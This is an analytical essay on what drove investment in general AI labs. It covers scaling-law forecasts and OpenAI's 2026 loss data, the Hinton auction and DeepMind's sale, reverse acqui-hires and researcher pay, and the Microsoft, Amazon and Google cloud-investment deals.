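OpenAI's founders expected to need billions of dollars before they had scaling results. By the company's own account, published in 2024 during its legal dispute with Musk, they worked out in early 2017 how much computing general AI might need and concluded that they would have to raise billions of dollars a year. OpenAI spent about $7.9 million on cloud computing that year. The account helps OpenAI's case, because the company gave its need for money as the reason for changing its legal form, but emails from the time support it. In December 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

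In May 2018 OpenAI published "AI and Compute", an analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. It found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. Had it doubled every two years, as chips usually do, it would have grown about sevenfold. The largest runs then used hardware worth single-digit millions of dollars, and the analysis suggested that a serious lab would soon need much more. But it covered how much compute labs had used, with little about what they had gained from it. Its trend also proved too steep. The research group Epoch AI later estimated that the compute used to train leading models grew by a factor of four to five each year, whereas the 2018 rate implied more than eleven.

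Microsoft made its first big investment in OpenAI in July 2019, before Kaplan and colleagues published the scaling formula in January 2020. Scaling may well have been part of the conversation anyway, since OpenAI could have shown Microsoft early results and GPT-2 had already improved with size across four versions in 2019. Baidu is harder to reconcile with the scaling view. It had power-law curves for four kinds of AI two years before OpenAI's paper, and money to spend, but it didn't use them to pursue general AI. The curves gave people who already wanted to build general AI a reason to go faster, but there is little sign that anyone else took up the goal because of them.

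The scaling argument reached investors through some of the people who developed it. Four of the ten people who wrote the 2020 paper, Kaplan, McCandlish, Tom Brown and Amodei, co-founded Anthropic the following year. In April 2023 TechCrunch reported on a pitch to investors in which Anthropic proposed to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than the best then available. The pitch presented the scaling argument as a budget, a schedule and a gain in capability. The gain in capability is the weak part, because ten times the compute reduces loss by 11%, and no formula converts that into "ten times more capable".

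Labs spent as if they expected the scaling curve to hold. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. It put GPT-4's cost at about $40 million in chips and energy, and expected the largest runs to pass $1 billion by 2027. By Kaplan's exponent, a 2.4-fold increase in spending lowers loss by about 4%, so the extra spending alone bought a modest gain each year.

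Chips have also become cheaper per unit of computing, and training methods have improved. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of the improvement in methods. In all three, the compute needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months, which is a three- to fourfold reduction each year.

Scaling laws are best at predicting what a lab will get for the money it spends on a final training run, but that run is not the largest part of its spending. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including roughly $5 billion on research and development. By the same estimate, the final runs of released models took only a minority of that $5 billion. The rest paid for experiments, failed runs and unreleased models, whose results scaling laws could not predict.

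### What a lower loss is worth

An investor who accepts the forecast of a model's loss still has to infer profit from it, and each step in that inference is less certain than the one before.

A lower loss usually comes with new abilities, but the formula does not predict which ones. On a set of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, a fall of 8%, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). OpenAI reported that GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam with a score near the top tenth of candidates, while GPT-3.5 had scored near the bottom tenth. Later researchers disputed the exact rank, though not that GPT-4 was much better. An investor who knew that loss would fall by 8% could not have guessed this improvement. When OpenAI released its loss figures in 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities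 would appear at which point on the scale, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

Abilities also improve without any fall in loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. They had roughly the same loss after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from later reinforcement learning, the reward-based method DeepMind used for its Atari player. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the industry's best score on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer and get much of their skill from this later training.

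Customers may not pay for the improvement either. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was OpenAI's largest model yet and, as the scaling law predicted, had a lower loss than GPT-4. OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens, thirty times the price of GPT-4o. Within two months it announced that it would stop offering the model to developers. GPT-4.5 failed commercially because a cheaper model was good enough for most uses.

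Diminishing returns seem to be the obvious objection, since in each row of the table a million dollars buys about a tenth as much reduction in loss as in the row before. Defenders of the spending reply that loss is the wrong measure of value. If a small fall in loss takes a model from failing at a job to doing it reliably, the last 5% may be worth more than the previous 50%. GPT-4's exam results suggest that this can happen. But this argument depends on the job market and on where such thresholds lie, so an investor who relies on it is going beyond what the scaling results predict.

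The formula does not predict who will profit. If two labs each spend $1 billion and reach the same loss, they will sell nearly identical services. Competition will then push prices towards the cost of running the models, so customers will get most of the benefit. By Kaplan's exponent, a rival with a tenth of the money reaches a loss only 12% higher. If the compute needed for a given performance falls threefold a year, a rival that waits can match a $100 million run for about $33 million after one year and $11 million after two, before counting any fall in chip prices.

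Published scaling curves gave no lab an advantage over its competitors, because they made large training runs more predictable and easier to finance for all of them. A lab can still gain an advantage if its lead attracts customers who then stay, or if few rivals can raise the money at all, and some investors have bet on that.

### OpenAI's curve bends in 2026

Outsiders could test little of this until late 2026 because labs had stopped publishing their models' losses. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki wanted labs to agree on common limits to how far they would lower loss until they could better understand and monitor their models.

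Two days later METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, analysed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). The paper plots the loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the lines, and the Swedish news site Techkoll gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

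Neither rate matches what the 2020 formula predicts. If training methods improved threefold a year and OpenAI bought no extra compute, Kaplan's exponent implies that loss should fall by about 5% a year, or 0.05 from GPT-4's level. The actual fall before 2026 was less than half that. After February it was three times the predicted fall, and a fall of 0.156 in a year from GPT-4's level corresponds to about 43 times more compute. These conversions are rough because Kaplan's team fitted the exponent to web text and OpenAI measured code, but the gaps are too wide for that difference to fully explain them.

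The most mundane explanation is that OpenAI had trouble with its large training runs and then solved it. The forum user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. On this account, the model that OpenAI finished around March 2026 combined two years of accumulated research with computing capacity that had grown in the meantime. The figures fit this account well. On Kaplan's exponent, the whole drop from GPT-4's 0.91 to about 0.76, the level at which OpenAI says a model began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, would take about 37 times the compute. Threefold efficiency gains each year for three years would supply 27 times. The total improvement is therefore close to what the old curve would have predicted, although it came late and over a short period.

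The philosopher Toby Ord distrusts the measurement. Recent models have trained on more code, so a test on code may overstate their ability, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found that the choice of test text made little difference to a similar analysis of models that anyone can download. This weakens Ord's case, but the objection could still hold for OpenAI's models.

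Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's had a break in 2026 to match the one in the loss. METR researchers suggested in early December that models differ in how well they use longer answers, so scores can rise while loss stays flat. Jared Kaplan, now chief scientist at Anthropic, made a similar point when he published the company's loss curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but notes that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's.

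Ivanov studied 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same loss, scores on Epoch AI's index still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best downloadable reasoning models overall. Lower loss therefore left about 52% of the progress unexplained, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If leading closed models behave similarly, which Ivanov does not assume, a funder who could forecast loss perfectly would be able to predict only about half of their progress.

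Pachocki concedes several of these gaps. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists the four problems he names: labs are hard to compare, loss is remote from tests of what a model can do, it doesn't capture advances outside pretraining, and nobody knows the floor, the lowest loss a model can reach. The unknown floor matters most to anyone paying for the next run, because near it the compute needed for each further gain grows far faster than Kaplan's exponent implies. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to the middle of that range takes about seven times the compute if the floor is far away, and could be impossible if the floor is close.

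OpenAI's record also complicates the scaling view of funding. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that pretraining had hardly improved by the time of GPT-5.2, nearly three years after GPT-4, so OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from later training. During that period, investors put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 and agreed in March 2025 to put in up to $40 billion. They couldn't see the loss curve, which was nearly flat for most of that time, but they could see ChatGPT's revenue and models that kept getting better for reasons the 2020 formula left out.

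## The view that scarce researchers set the price

Scaling results became useful for budgeting once labs were spending heavily on computing, but labs were not doing so in 2012. Alex Krizhevsky, the Toronto student who wrote AlexNet's code, worked in his bedroom with two graphics cards bought by his supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton. Anyone could buy the same cards, but very few people could have used them to build AlexNet.

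On this view, the first large sums went to hiring researchers. Only a few dozen could train deep networks (neural networks with many layers), and several rich companies wanted them at the same time. These companies found it easier to buy a researcher's company than to pay an unheard-of salary. Venture investors then saw that companies would buy a research start-up that had no product.

Researchers were scarce because neural networks had been unpopular for so long. *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy* (Metz, 2021) reports that most of the field had given up on them by 2000, and that those who persisted often disguised the term in papers they submitted to journals. Hinton's university refused for years to hire a second professor to work with him. With so few supervisors, there were few students. MIT Technology Review's *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?*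 (2014) quotes an estimate by Yoshua Bengio, a leading researcher in Montreal, that there were only about 50 deep-learning experts in the world, many of them still graduate students.

### The auction at Lake Tahoe

Days after the AlexNet paper appeared in autumn 2012, Kai Yu, a researcher at Baidu, emailed Hinton. A Baidu vice-president soon offered $12 million for a few years' work by Hinton, Krizhevsky and another student, Ilya Sutskever. Other companies were calling too, so Hinton asked Baidu whether he could invite competing offers, and Baidu agreed.

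Hinton and his two students thought that these companies would pay far more for a business than for three new employees, so they set up DNNresearch, which had no product and no plan to make one. In the podcast *Machine Learning*, Hinton tells the computer scientist Tom Mitchell that its only purpose was to get them hired. Hinton had no idea what they were worth, and the head of his department, an expert on auctions, advised him to hold one.

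Hinton ran the auction by email that December, from a hotel room at Lake Tahoe during the field's main annual conference. He did not tell the bidders who their rivals were. After each bid, the others had an hour to raise the price by at least $1 million. If nobody did, the last bidder won.

The four bidders were Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind. DeepMind, then struggling to complete a funding round, offered shares instead of cash and soon dropped out. Microsoft left as the price passed $20 million, came back, and left for good at about $22 million. Google and Baidu kept bidding, often a minute or two before the deadline, and Hinton shortened the bidding window to half an hour. At $44 million, close to midnight, he paused the auction to get some sleep. The next day he ended it and sold the company to Google.

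Google's bidders thought Hinton was joking when he stopped the bidding at $44 million, because the price was still rising. He had worked at Google that summer and liked the people there, and a bad back kept him from flying to China. The price, $14.7 million a person, was therefore less than he could have got. Google had recently given his university research group $600,000, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google* (2013), and the sale price was about 73 times that.

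Companies can hire a whole team without buying its employer, so the decision to set up DNNresearch needs explaining. Coyle and Polsky (2013), in *Acqui-hiring*, interviewed entrepreneurs, investors and lawyers in Silicon Valley about purchases made mainly to acquire staff. They argue that the main reason for these purchases is social. Californian law lets engineers leave, but their investors then get nothing, and engineers who may need those investors again don't want that reputation. Tax also favours a purchase. The social explanation doesn't apply to DNNresearch, which had no outside investors. Hinton's own reasoning fits better. He thought a company could pay $44 million for a business without having to explain to its other engineers why three colleagues earned so much more.

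### What Google paid for DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind thirteen months after the auction. The reported prices differ by hundreds of millions of dollars, probably because some reports confused pounds with dollars. The Guardian first gave the price as $400 million (£242 million), the dollar figure in the earliest reports, then corrected it to £400 million, or $650 million, in *Google acquires UK artificial intelligence startup Deepmind for £400m* (2014). Later accounts of $600 million or more are much closer to the corrected figure.

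DeepMind had at least 50 staff, according to Silicon UK, though Hassabis later said it had around 100, as quoted in Business Insider's *DeepMind's CEO told Prince Harry his AI lab now employs 700 staff*. Google paid $650 million for the company, or between $6.5 million and $13 million per employee, somewhat less than it had paid for each member of DNNresearch. Bengio thought that DeepMind employed about a dozen of the world's 50 or so deep-learning experts and that Google bought it mainly for this reason. If Google was paying only for those experts, it paid about $54 million for each.

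Those figures overstate the price of the people because they leave out everything else Google got, including the Atari software and a working research organisation. But they show why a company without revenue could cost so much, since any buyer who wanted a dozen such researchers in one place had very few alternatives.

### The first proof of an exit

Investors exit a start-up when they turn their shares into cash, usually because another company buys it or it lists on a stock exchange. In 2010 investors could reasonably doubt that a company trying to build general AI would ever offer an exit.

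At a price of $650 million, Thiel's 27% stake was worth about $178 million. Hodson's figure of about a fiftyfold return implies that the fund had invested roughly $3.5 million in total. That is more than the $2.3 million it paid in the first round, so it probably bought shares in a later round too. Musk's 3% was worth about $20 million. Hinton, who had turned down DeepMind's shares as payment for his own company, held 13,126 of them by then, worth about half a million dollars.

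Later investors did less well, but still very well for a three-year-old company. The founders held 31% of the shares, which left about $450 million for investors and staff. Silicon UK reports that DeepMind had raised more than $50 million, so its investors made somewhat less than nine times their money on average.

The sale meant an investor could now make money even if the research failed. Suppose she pays $10 million for a fifth of a start-up with ten sought-after researchers. Its method doesn't work, but a large company buys the start-up for $10 million a researcher, or $100 million. Her fifth is worth $20 million, twice what she put in. In practice she may get less, because the buyer can offer most of the money to the researchers and little to the shareholders. Coyle and Polsky found no settled custom for dividing the price, but predicted that investors would come to expect at least their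 money back.

Large companies kept buying AI start-ups. The Economist's 2016 article *Million-Dollar Babies* cites an estimate that technology giants spent about $8.5 billion on deals in 2015. But it is hard to find venture funds that backed a general AI lab because of DeepMind's sale. OpenAI had no shares to sell them, and most stayed out of such labs until 2023. The sale seems to have helped ordinary AI start-ups sooner than labs like DeepMind.

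### Hiring the staff and licensing the technology

In 2024 large companies began to pay for people through a new kind of deal, which lawyers call a reverse acqui-hire. The buyer hires a start-up's leaders and many of its researchers, and pays the start-up for a licence to use its technology. The start-up continues to exist, often with a new chief executive and less ambitious plans.

| Start-up | Buyer | Date | Raised beforehand | Reported payment | Who moved |
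|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Microsoft | March 2024 | about $1.5bn | about $650m | almost all the staff |
| Adept | Amazon | June 2024 | about $415m | about $330m | founders and part of the team |
| Character.AI | Google | August 2024 | about $190m | about $2.7bn | both founders and about 30 staff |

A licence gives the buyer some protection when its new recruits use what they learned in their old job. LeadDev, a trade publication for engineering managers, describes how hiring a prominent engineer can bring a lawsuit over trade secrets. Regulators suspected that buyers also wanted to avoid merger rules. If so, this failed in Britain, where the competition regulator, the CMA, treated the hiring as a merger in *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) before clearing it.

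Inflection's investors got roughly what Coyle and Polsky had predicted. The venture firm Heavybit says they reportedly received between 1 and 1.5 times their money. Microsoft's $650 million could not by itself have repaid investors' $1.5 billion, so either Inflection had a good deal of money left or its largest backers, including Microsoft, took less. The price paid for a team had come to give its investors modest protection against losses.

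Character.AI's investors did much better. Its co-founder Noam Shazeer had helped invent the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, while at Google. He left in 2021, and Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought him back.

Meta intensified the competition for researchers in 2025. In June it agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to run a new superintelligence lab. Meta then made offers to researchers at rival labs. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down about $125 million over four years from Meta and then accepted about $250 million. Around a decade earlier, $1 million a year at Google, half of it in shares, was remarkable enough pay for a new PhD graduate that his supervisor cited it as a warning to Canadian business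 leaders, according to The Logic's *The Vector Institute at five*.

Researchers could also leave to start their own labs, and investors now funded them. Sutskever, one of the three people Google bought in 2012, co-founded OpenAI and left it in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence. That company has raised $3 billion, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), and has disclosed almost nothing about its work. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025 and raised $2 billion in its first round. Yann LeCun left Meta that year to found AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026. Investors backed all three founders on their records, without waiting for a product, and Hassabis had no such record in 2010.

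### Whether pay followed the money

One objection is that researchers are expensive because capital is abundant, and not the other way round. Google was already rich in 2014, and a shortage of researchers had not created its wealth. The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* reports that Google had $56.5 billion in spare cash and had just paid $3.2 billion for Nest, a maker of household thermostats. DeepMind cost about a fifth as much as Nest.

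The objection is correct that the money existed, but that doesn't explain why so much of it went to deep learning. Researchers' pay was high well before independent labs had easy access to capital, which favours the scarcity view for the early years. Google paid $44 million for three people while DeepMind, with a far broader plan, was struggling to meet its payroll. By January 2014, Microsoft's head of research was comparing deep-learning experts' seven-figure salaries to those of newly recruited American football quarterbacks. OpenAI paid Sutskever about $1.9 million in 2016, according to its tax filing, although it was a non-profit. Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI three years later.

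After 2023 the order reversed, with Microsoft, Amazon and Google promising billions to labs before Meta made its offers. Universities had also trained many more researchers by then. Bengio, for one, planned to go from four graduate students to 15 in 2014. Pay still rose, which scarcity alone can't explain, because a researcher who directs more computing is worth more. In 2024, making OpenAI's $5 billion of research computing 2% more efficient would have saved $100 million, whereas the same improvement on Krizhevsky's two graphics cards would have saved almost nothing.

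The scarcity of researchers explains the deals of 2012 to 2014 well, and it helps explain why a large company would pay for a lab that had no customers yet. It is a poor explanation for the billions invested in 2023, most of which paid for computing.

### How quickly people can leave

Investors who fund a company for its researchers can lose what they paid for when those people leave. A data centre takes a year or more to build, and its owner can't move it to a rival in a few days. Inflection lost nearly all its staff nine months after its $1.3 billion round. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and within three days more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. The board agreed to bring him back. At Thinking Machines, two co-founders returned to OpenAI in January 2026, six months after the $2 billion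 round.

Pay is also easier to cut than construction contracts, and the part paid in shares falls automatically with the share price. A researcher who receives half of her $1 million pay in shares loses a quarter of the total if the share price halves. In 2015, when DeepMind lost £54.3 million, its payroll and related costs were £44.3 million, so a parent that wanted to save money would have had to cut staff. By 2024 a lab's largest cost was computing, and dismissing researchers would have saved much less.

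When a researcher leaves one lab for another, the old employer loses money but the field as a whole does not. For total funding to fall, the rich companies that compete for these people would have to stop hiring them. If only venture investors lose interest, a struggling lab can still sell itself to a large company, as DeepMind did. If the large companies are in trouble, the offers disappear just when the labs need them, and the investor with a fifth of the imaginary start-up gets nothing back.

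In a recovery, former colleagues could start a new lab within weeks of getting funding, but training a new researcher takes years. New money would therefore raise the pay of existing researchers well before it produced many more of them.

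## The view that rivalry among rich technology companies opened the purse

The companies that bid for researchers could afford to because they earned enormous profits from their other businesses. On the rivalry view, their fear of one another also explains most of the other money invested in general AI. A company with a valuable business to protect may gain from funding general AI, even if the investment would lose money for anyone else, because a competitor might otherwise get the technology. If the company also rents out computing power, it gets part of its money back when the lab it funded pays for computing.

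### A poor bet that can be worth making

Suppose a lab wants $1 billion and has a 5% chance of building something very valuable. An investor who provides it would get shares worth $8 billion if the lab succeeds and nothing if it fails. On average the shares are worth $400 million, so a venture fund should refuse.

A cloud company, which rents out computing power from its data centres, considers the same deal. It can require the lab to spend $800 million of the money on its computing, which costs $480 million to supply. It also expects to lose $10 billion in profit on its other products if the lab succeeds as a competitor's partner. An exclusive deal would remove that risk.

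| Expected gain or loss | Venture fund | Cloud company |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the shares | −$1,000m | −$1,000m |
| Average value of the shares (5% of $8bn) | +$400m | +$400m |
| Profit on the lab's cloud bill | none | +$320m |
| Loss avoided on other products (5% of $10bn) | none | +$500m |
| Total | −$600m | +$220m |

The cloud company gets $800 million back as revenue, but only $320 million of that is a gain, and only if it has spare machines. If its data centres were already full, the lab would displace customers willing to pay the same $800 million, and the company would expect to lose $100 million. If no competitor wanted the lab and the lab itself posed no threat, the company would expect to lose $280 million.

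Competition also raises the price. This company would break even paying $1.22 billion for the same shares and cloud contract. Two such companies bidding against each other could push the price close to that, and the lab would get most of the benefit.

### Microsoft buys a famous customer, 2016

Microsoft is the best real case to study because lawsuits have made public some of its executives' emails about OpenAI. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reviewed more than 200 court documents, many from Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose.

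Hours after OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, asked his staff whether anyone had invited Microsoft to take part. He had noticed Amazon's cloud business, AWS, among the donors. Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, was five years old and trying to catch up with AWS.

Amazon was giving OpenAI $50 million worth of computing for $10 million under a contract due for renewal in September 2016. Microsoft offered $60 million worth for the same price. According to emails quoted in PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now*, OpenAI paid 24 cents an hour for each graphics processor, against a list price of $1.15. Altman described the deal to Musk as a $50 million donation, which is the list value minus what OpenAI paid. Microsoft expected to lose $15 million over three years, less than a third of that amount.

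GeekWire describes an internal Microsoft slide deck from August 2016 that listed the benefits of working with OpenAI: a reputation for leadership in AI, a "halo effect" for Azure's new graphics processors, and an audience of developers and start-ups. These are reasons to sponsor a well-known customer. Microsoft got no stake in OpenAI and, judging by its executives' later complaints, little access to the research.

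### Microsoft says no, 2017 to 2018

OpenAI used up three years' worth of computing in half the time. In August 2017 its software beat a professional player at Dota 2, and Nadella sent his congratulations. Altman soon replied asking for much more computing. He wanted to move on to the full game, with teams of five, and thought it would take about $300 million of computing at list prices. OpenAI could pay for only a little of it.

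Jason Zander, who ran Azure, calculated that the deal would cost Microsoft about $150 million more than the existing contract and called it a non-starter. In another email, quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft feared that OpenAI might jump to Amazon and badmouth Azure*, he wrote that it would make sense only if it brought in at least $500 million of extra revenue that Microsoft could not get more efficiently. That revenue would cover the extra $150 million if Microsoft kept about 30 cents of each dollar.

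The subject of the research also hurt OpenAI's request, because Microsoft's publicists believed Nadella wanted no association with machines beating humans. Altman then proposed a partnership with Xbox, Microsoft's games division, which liked the idea but would not pay for the $35 million to $50 million of extra credits that OpenAI wanted.

Nadella raised the matter again in January 2018. Musk was telling people that OpenAI was close to a breakthrough in general AI, but Nadella could not tell what the research was or how it would help Microsoft. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, was highly sceptical and complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft as "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn't impressed by OpenAI's early work* (2026) quotes Harry Shum, the head of AI research, who had visited OpenAI about a year earlier and seen no immediate breakthrough.

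The executives were still afraid of losing OpenAI to Amazon. Scott worried that OpenAI would leave "in a huff" and disparage Azure on the way out. Zander's worst case was that OpenAI would then produce a big innovation and share it with Microsoft's competitors. He thought Microsoft could walk away only if it was convinced that OpenAI would create nothing unique and valuable.

Microsoft walked away, and OpenAI took its Dota project to Google's cloud. This counts against the simplest version of the rivalry view. Senior executives had described the danger clearly, but they would not spend $35 million to $50 million in credits to avoid it because they doubted the research. If the imaginary lab's chance of success falls from 5% to 1%, the cloud company's expected gain of $220 million becomes a loss of $500 million, even though a competitor getting the technology would hurt it just as much.

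### The first billion, 2019

Eighteen months later Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. Scott had made the case for investing in an email to Nadella and Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, on 12 June 2019. A court later released the email, Nadella and Scott's *Thoughts on OpenAI* (2019), with much of the text blacked out. Scott now thought it had been a mistake to dismiss the labs over their game-playing "stunts", because they had since used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft could not easily copy.

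Scott's main example was BERT, a language model from Google. Microsoft had Google's design, but it took about six months to train the large version, with 340 million parameters, because its infrastructure was inadequate. Google had built BERT at least six months before Microsoft began, so it had a year to put the model into products and start on larger ones. Models like BERT had just improved Google Search by ten percentage points on a question-answering measure that Microsoft tracked. Scott also found Gmail's auto-complete "scarily good". He judged Microsoft to be several years behind in the scale of its machine learning.

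Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, the same day, saying it explained why he wanted the deal. Hood and Scott then asked the board for $1 billion. According to GeekWire, they warned in their memo that building a programme without OpenAI would be slow and risky, and argued that Azure needed a customer whose work was demanding enough to show what infrastructure to build. Google already had such a customer in its own researchers.

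Gates wanted Microsoft to build the technology itself. Nadella later testified that he and Scott chose OpenAI because they thought its work on large language models was more promising than the other approaches at the time.

The contract gave Microsoft much more than the 2016 discount had. OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would become its exclusive cloud provider. Microsoft also got a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology and an option to invest a second billion. SiliconANGLE (2019) reported that Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, called the first billion a cash investment. Altman said most of it would go on computing, and other accounts describe part of it as cloud credits. Whether the money came as cash or credits mattered little to either side, because Microsoft was to be the only supplier. Fortune (2019) pointed out within days that some of the money might return to Microsoft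 as cloud purchases. Hood had already told colleagues that, if OpenAI succeeded, Azure revenue would far exceed the capped return on the investment.

Microsoft feared Amazon both when it refused OpenAI in January 2018 and when it invested in July 2019, so that fear cannot explain the change. Between those dates, Google used language models to improve search and email, where Microsoft competed with it, and OpenAI moved towards language models as well. By July 2019, OpenAI had also created a company with limited profits in which outsiders could invest, and Reid Hoffman, who sat on Microsoft's board, was already putting money into it. Microsoft had refused to lose $150 million on a discount for OpenAI, but it then risked nearly seven times as much in return for a stake, a licence and an exclusive customer.

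Microsoft (2019) spoke of delivering on the promise of general AI when it announced the investment, but in the parts of Scott's email that the court released, he worried about search, Gmail and data centres. Google could do serious damage to Microsoft with a language model far short of general AI, so Microsoft's executives had reason to invest whether or not they believed OpenAI would achieve its stated aim.

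### From fear of Google to fear of OpenAI, 2022 to 2023

Microsoft agreed in March 2021 to invest up to $2 billion more and kept the deal private for nearly two years. By the spring of 2022 it was preparing to add another $10 billion. That April Nadella raised a new worry, writing that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft, according to GeekWire. In the 1980s IBM had built a successful personal computer but bought its operating system from Microsoft, then a small supplier, which went on to become the more important company.

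The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become 'the next IBM.'* describes Microsoft's investment in OpenAI as a hedge, made because Nadella feared that Microsoft would become irrelevant. That is only partly right, because the danger came from OpenAI itself. An investor can hedge against a competitor by buying into a potential partner, but each new billion made Microsoft more dependent on OpenAI. Nadella testified that Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, so its own AI teams would have to give up scarce computing. When computing is scarce, an investor gains less from the lab's cloud bill, as the payoff example showed for full data centres.

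Microsoft's access to the technology protected it against that dependence. Nadella said in November 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights, the people and the computing to continue the work. Microsoft also wanted to see sales. Mira Murati, then a senior OpenAI executive, testified that Altman had told her OpenAI needed to reach $100 million in revenue in 2022 for Microsoft to keep investing.

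In January 2023 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, sent the board a memo that projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of about $13 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) calls the $92 billion a target. It was reportedly also the cap on the profits OpenAI could pay Microsoft, so it was probably the most Microsoft could receive rather than the return it expected. A footnote allowed the figure to rise 20% a year from 2025, which would roughly double it in four years.

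If the only possible outcomes were $92 billion or nothing, Microsoft would break even with a 14% chance of success, before counting any profit on cloud services. Nadella told the court that the return could just as easily have been zero. But ChatGPT was already a success, so believing in a 14% chance no longer took much faith. Fear of competitors may still have made Microsoft move faster and accept more risk, but an ordinary investor could have defended the deal on its expected return alone.

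The bet paid off on paper, with Microsoft's stake of about 27% worth $228 billion in May 2026, according to Channels TV's *Microsoft Boss To Testify On His Role In OpenAI's Founding* (2026). However, the $13 billion understates what Microsoft risked. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that its total spending related to OpenAI, including data centres and the cost of running them, would exceed $100 billion by June 2026. He put direct revenue from the partnership at about $9.5 billion up to March 2025. The two totals cover different periods, and Microsoft can use the data centres for other customers, but a cloud company must spend heavily on buildings and chips before it starts to recover its investment.

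### Amazon and Google back Anthropic

Amazon's position in 2023 resembled Microsoft's in 2019, with a large cloud business and no leading general AI lab. Amazon had also lost OpenAI, the most famous lab, as a customer to Microsoft in 2016, and Microsoft now had exclusive rights to supply it. Amazon's first commitment to Anthropic fits the rivalry view well. In November 2024 Amazon doubled that commitment to $8 billion, and Anthropic named AWS its main training partner and agreed to use Amazon-designed chips.

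Google is the harder case because it already owned an AI lab, DeepMind. But Google also sells cloud services and designs AI chips, and if Anthropic had depended on Amazon alone, a competitor would have gained a customer and a source of knowledge. Google had already invested $550 million in Anthropic in 2023 before its promise that October.

The terms became clearer in January 2025, when staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, published a year-long study. Their report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), draws on internal documents that the five companies had to hand over. The table gives the report's summary of the publicly reported sums.

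| Investor and lab | Invested or promised | Lab's commitment to spend on the investor's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75bn | "billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8bn | at least $4bn, excluding any commitment tied to the second $4bn |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55bn | at least $3bn |

In the autumn of 2023, Amazon and Google had together invested or promised up to $6.55 billion in Anthropic, which had agreed to spend at least $7 billion on their clouds. The two companies therefore stood to receive as much in cloud revenue as they invested, although Anthropic could pay its cloud bills from its own revenue or other shareholders' money.

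### Credits, exclusivity and money that returns

The FTC staff call this circular spending and suggest it may be one way for cloud companies to limit their potential losses. Suppose Amazon invests $4 billion and the lab spends all of it on Amazon's cloud. If supplying the computing costs Amazon $2.4 billion, it has in effect bought the shares at a 40% discount. Amazon's cloud revenue also rises by $4 billion, so part of what looks to outsiders like independent demand for AI is Amazon's own money.

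One company said publicly that a separate team decided on its investment and that the cloud contract was a different matter. The FTC staff found that several companies' internal documents linked the two, and one listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. Another noted that it had little to lose even if the lab ran out of money, since it could use the machines itself or rent them to other customers. That argument works if a single lab fails, but if demand for AI computing fell everywhere at once, far fewer customers would be available to take over the machines.

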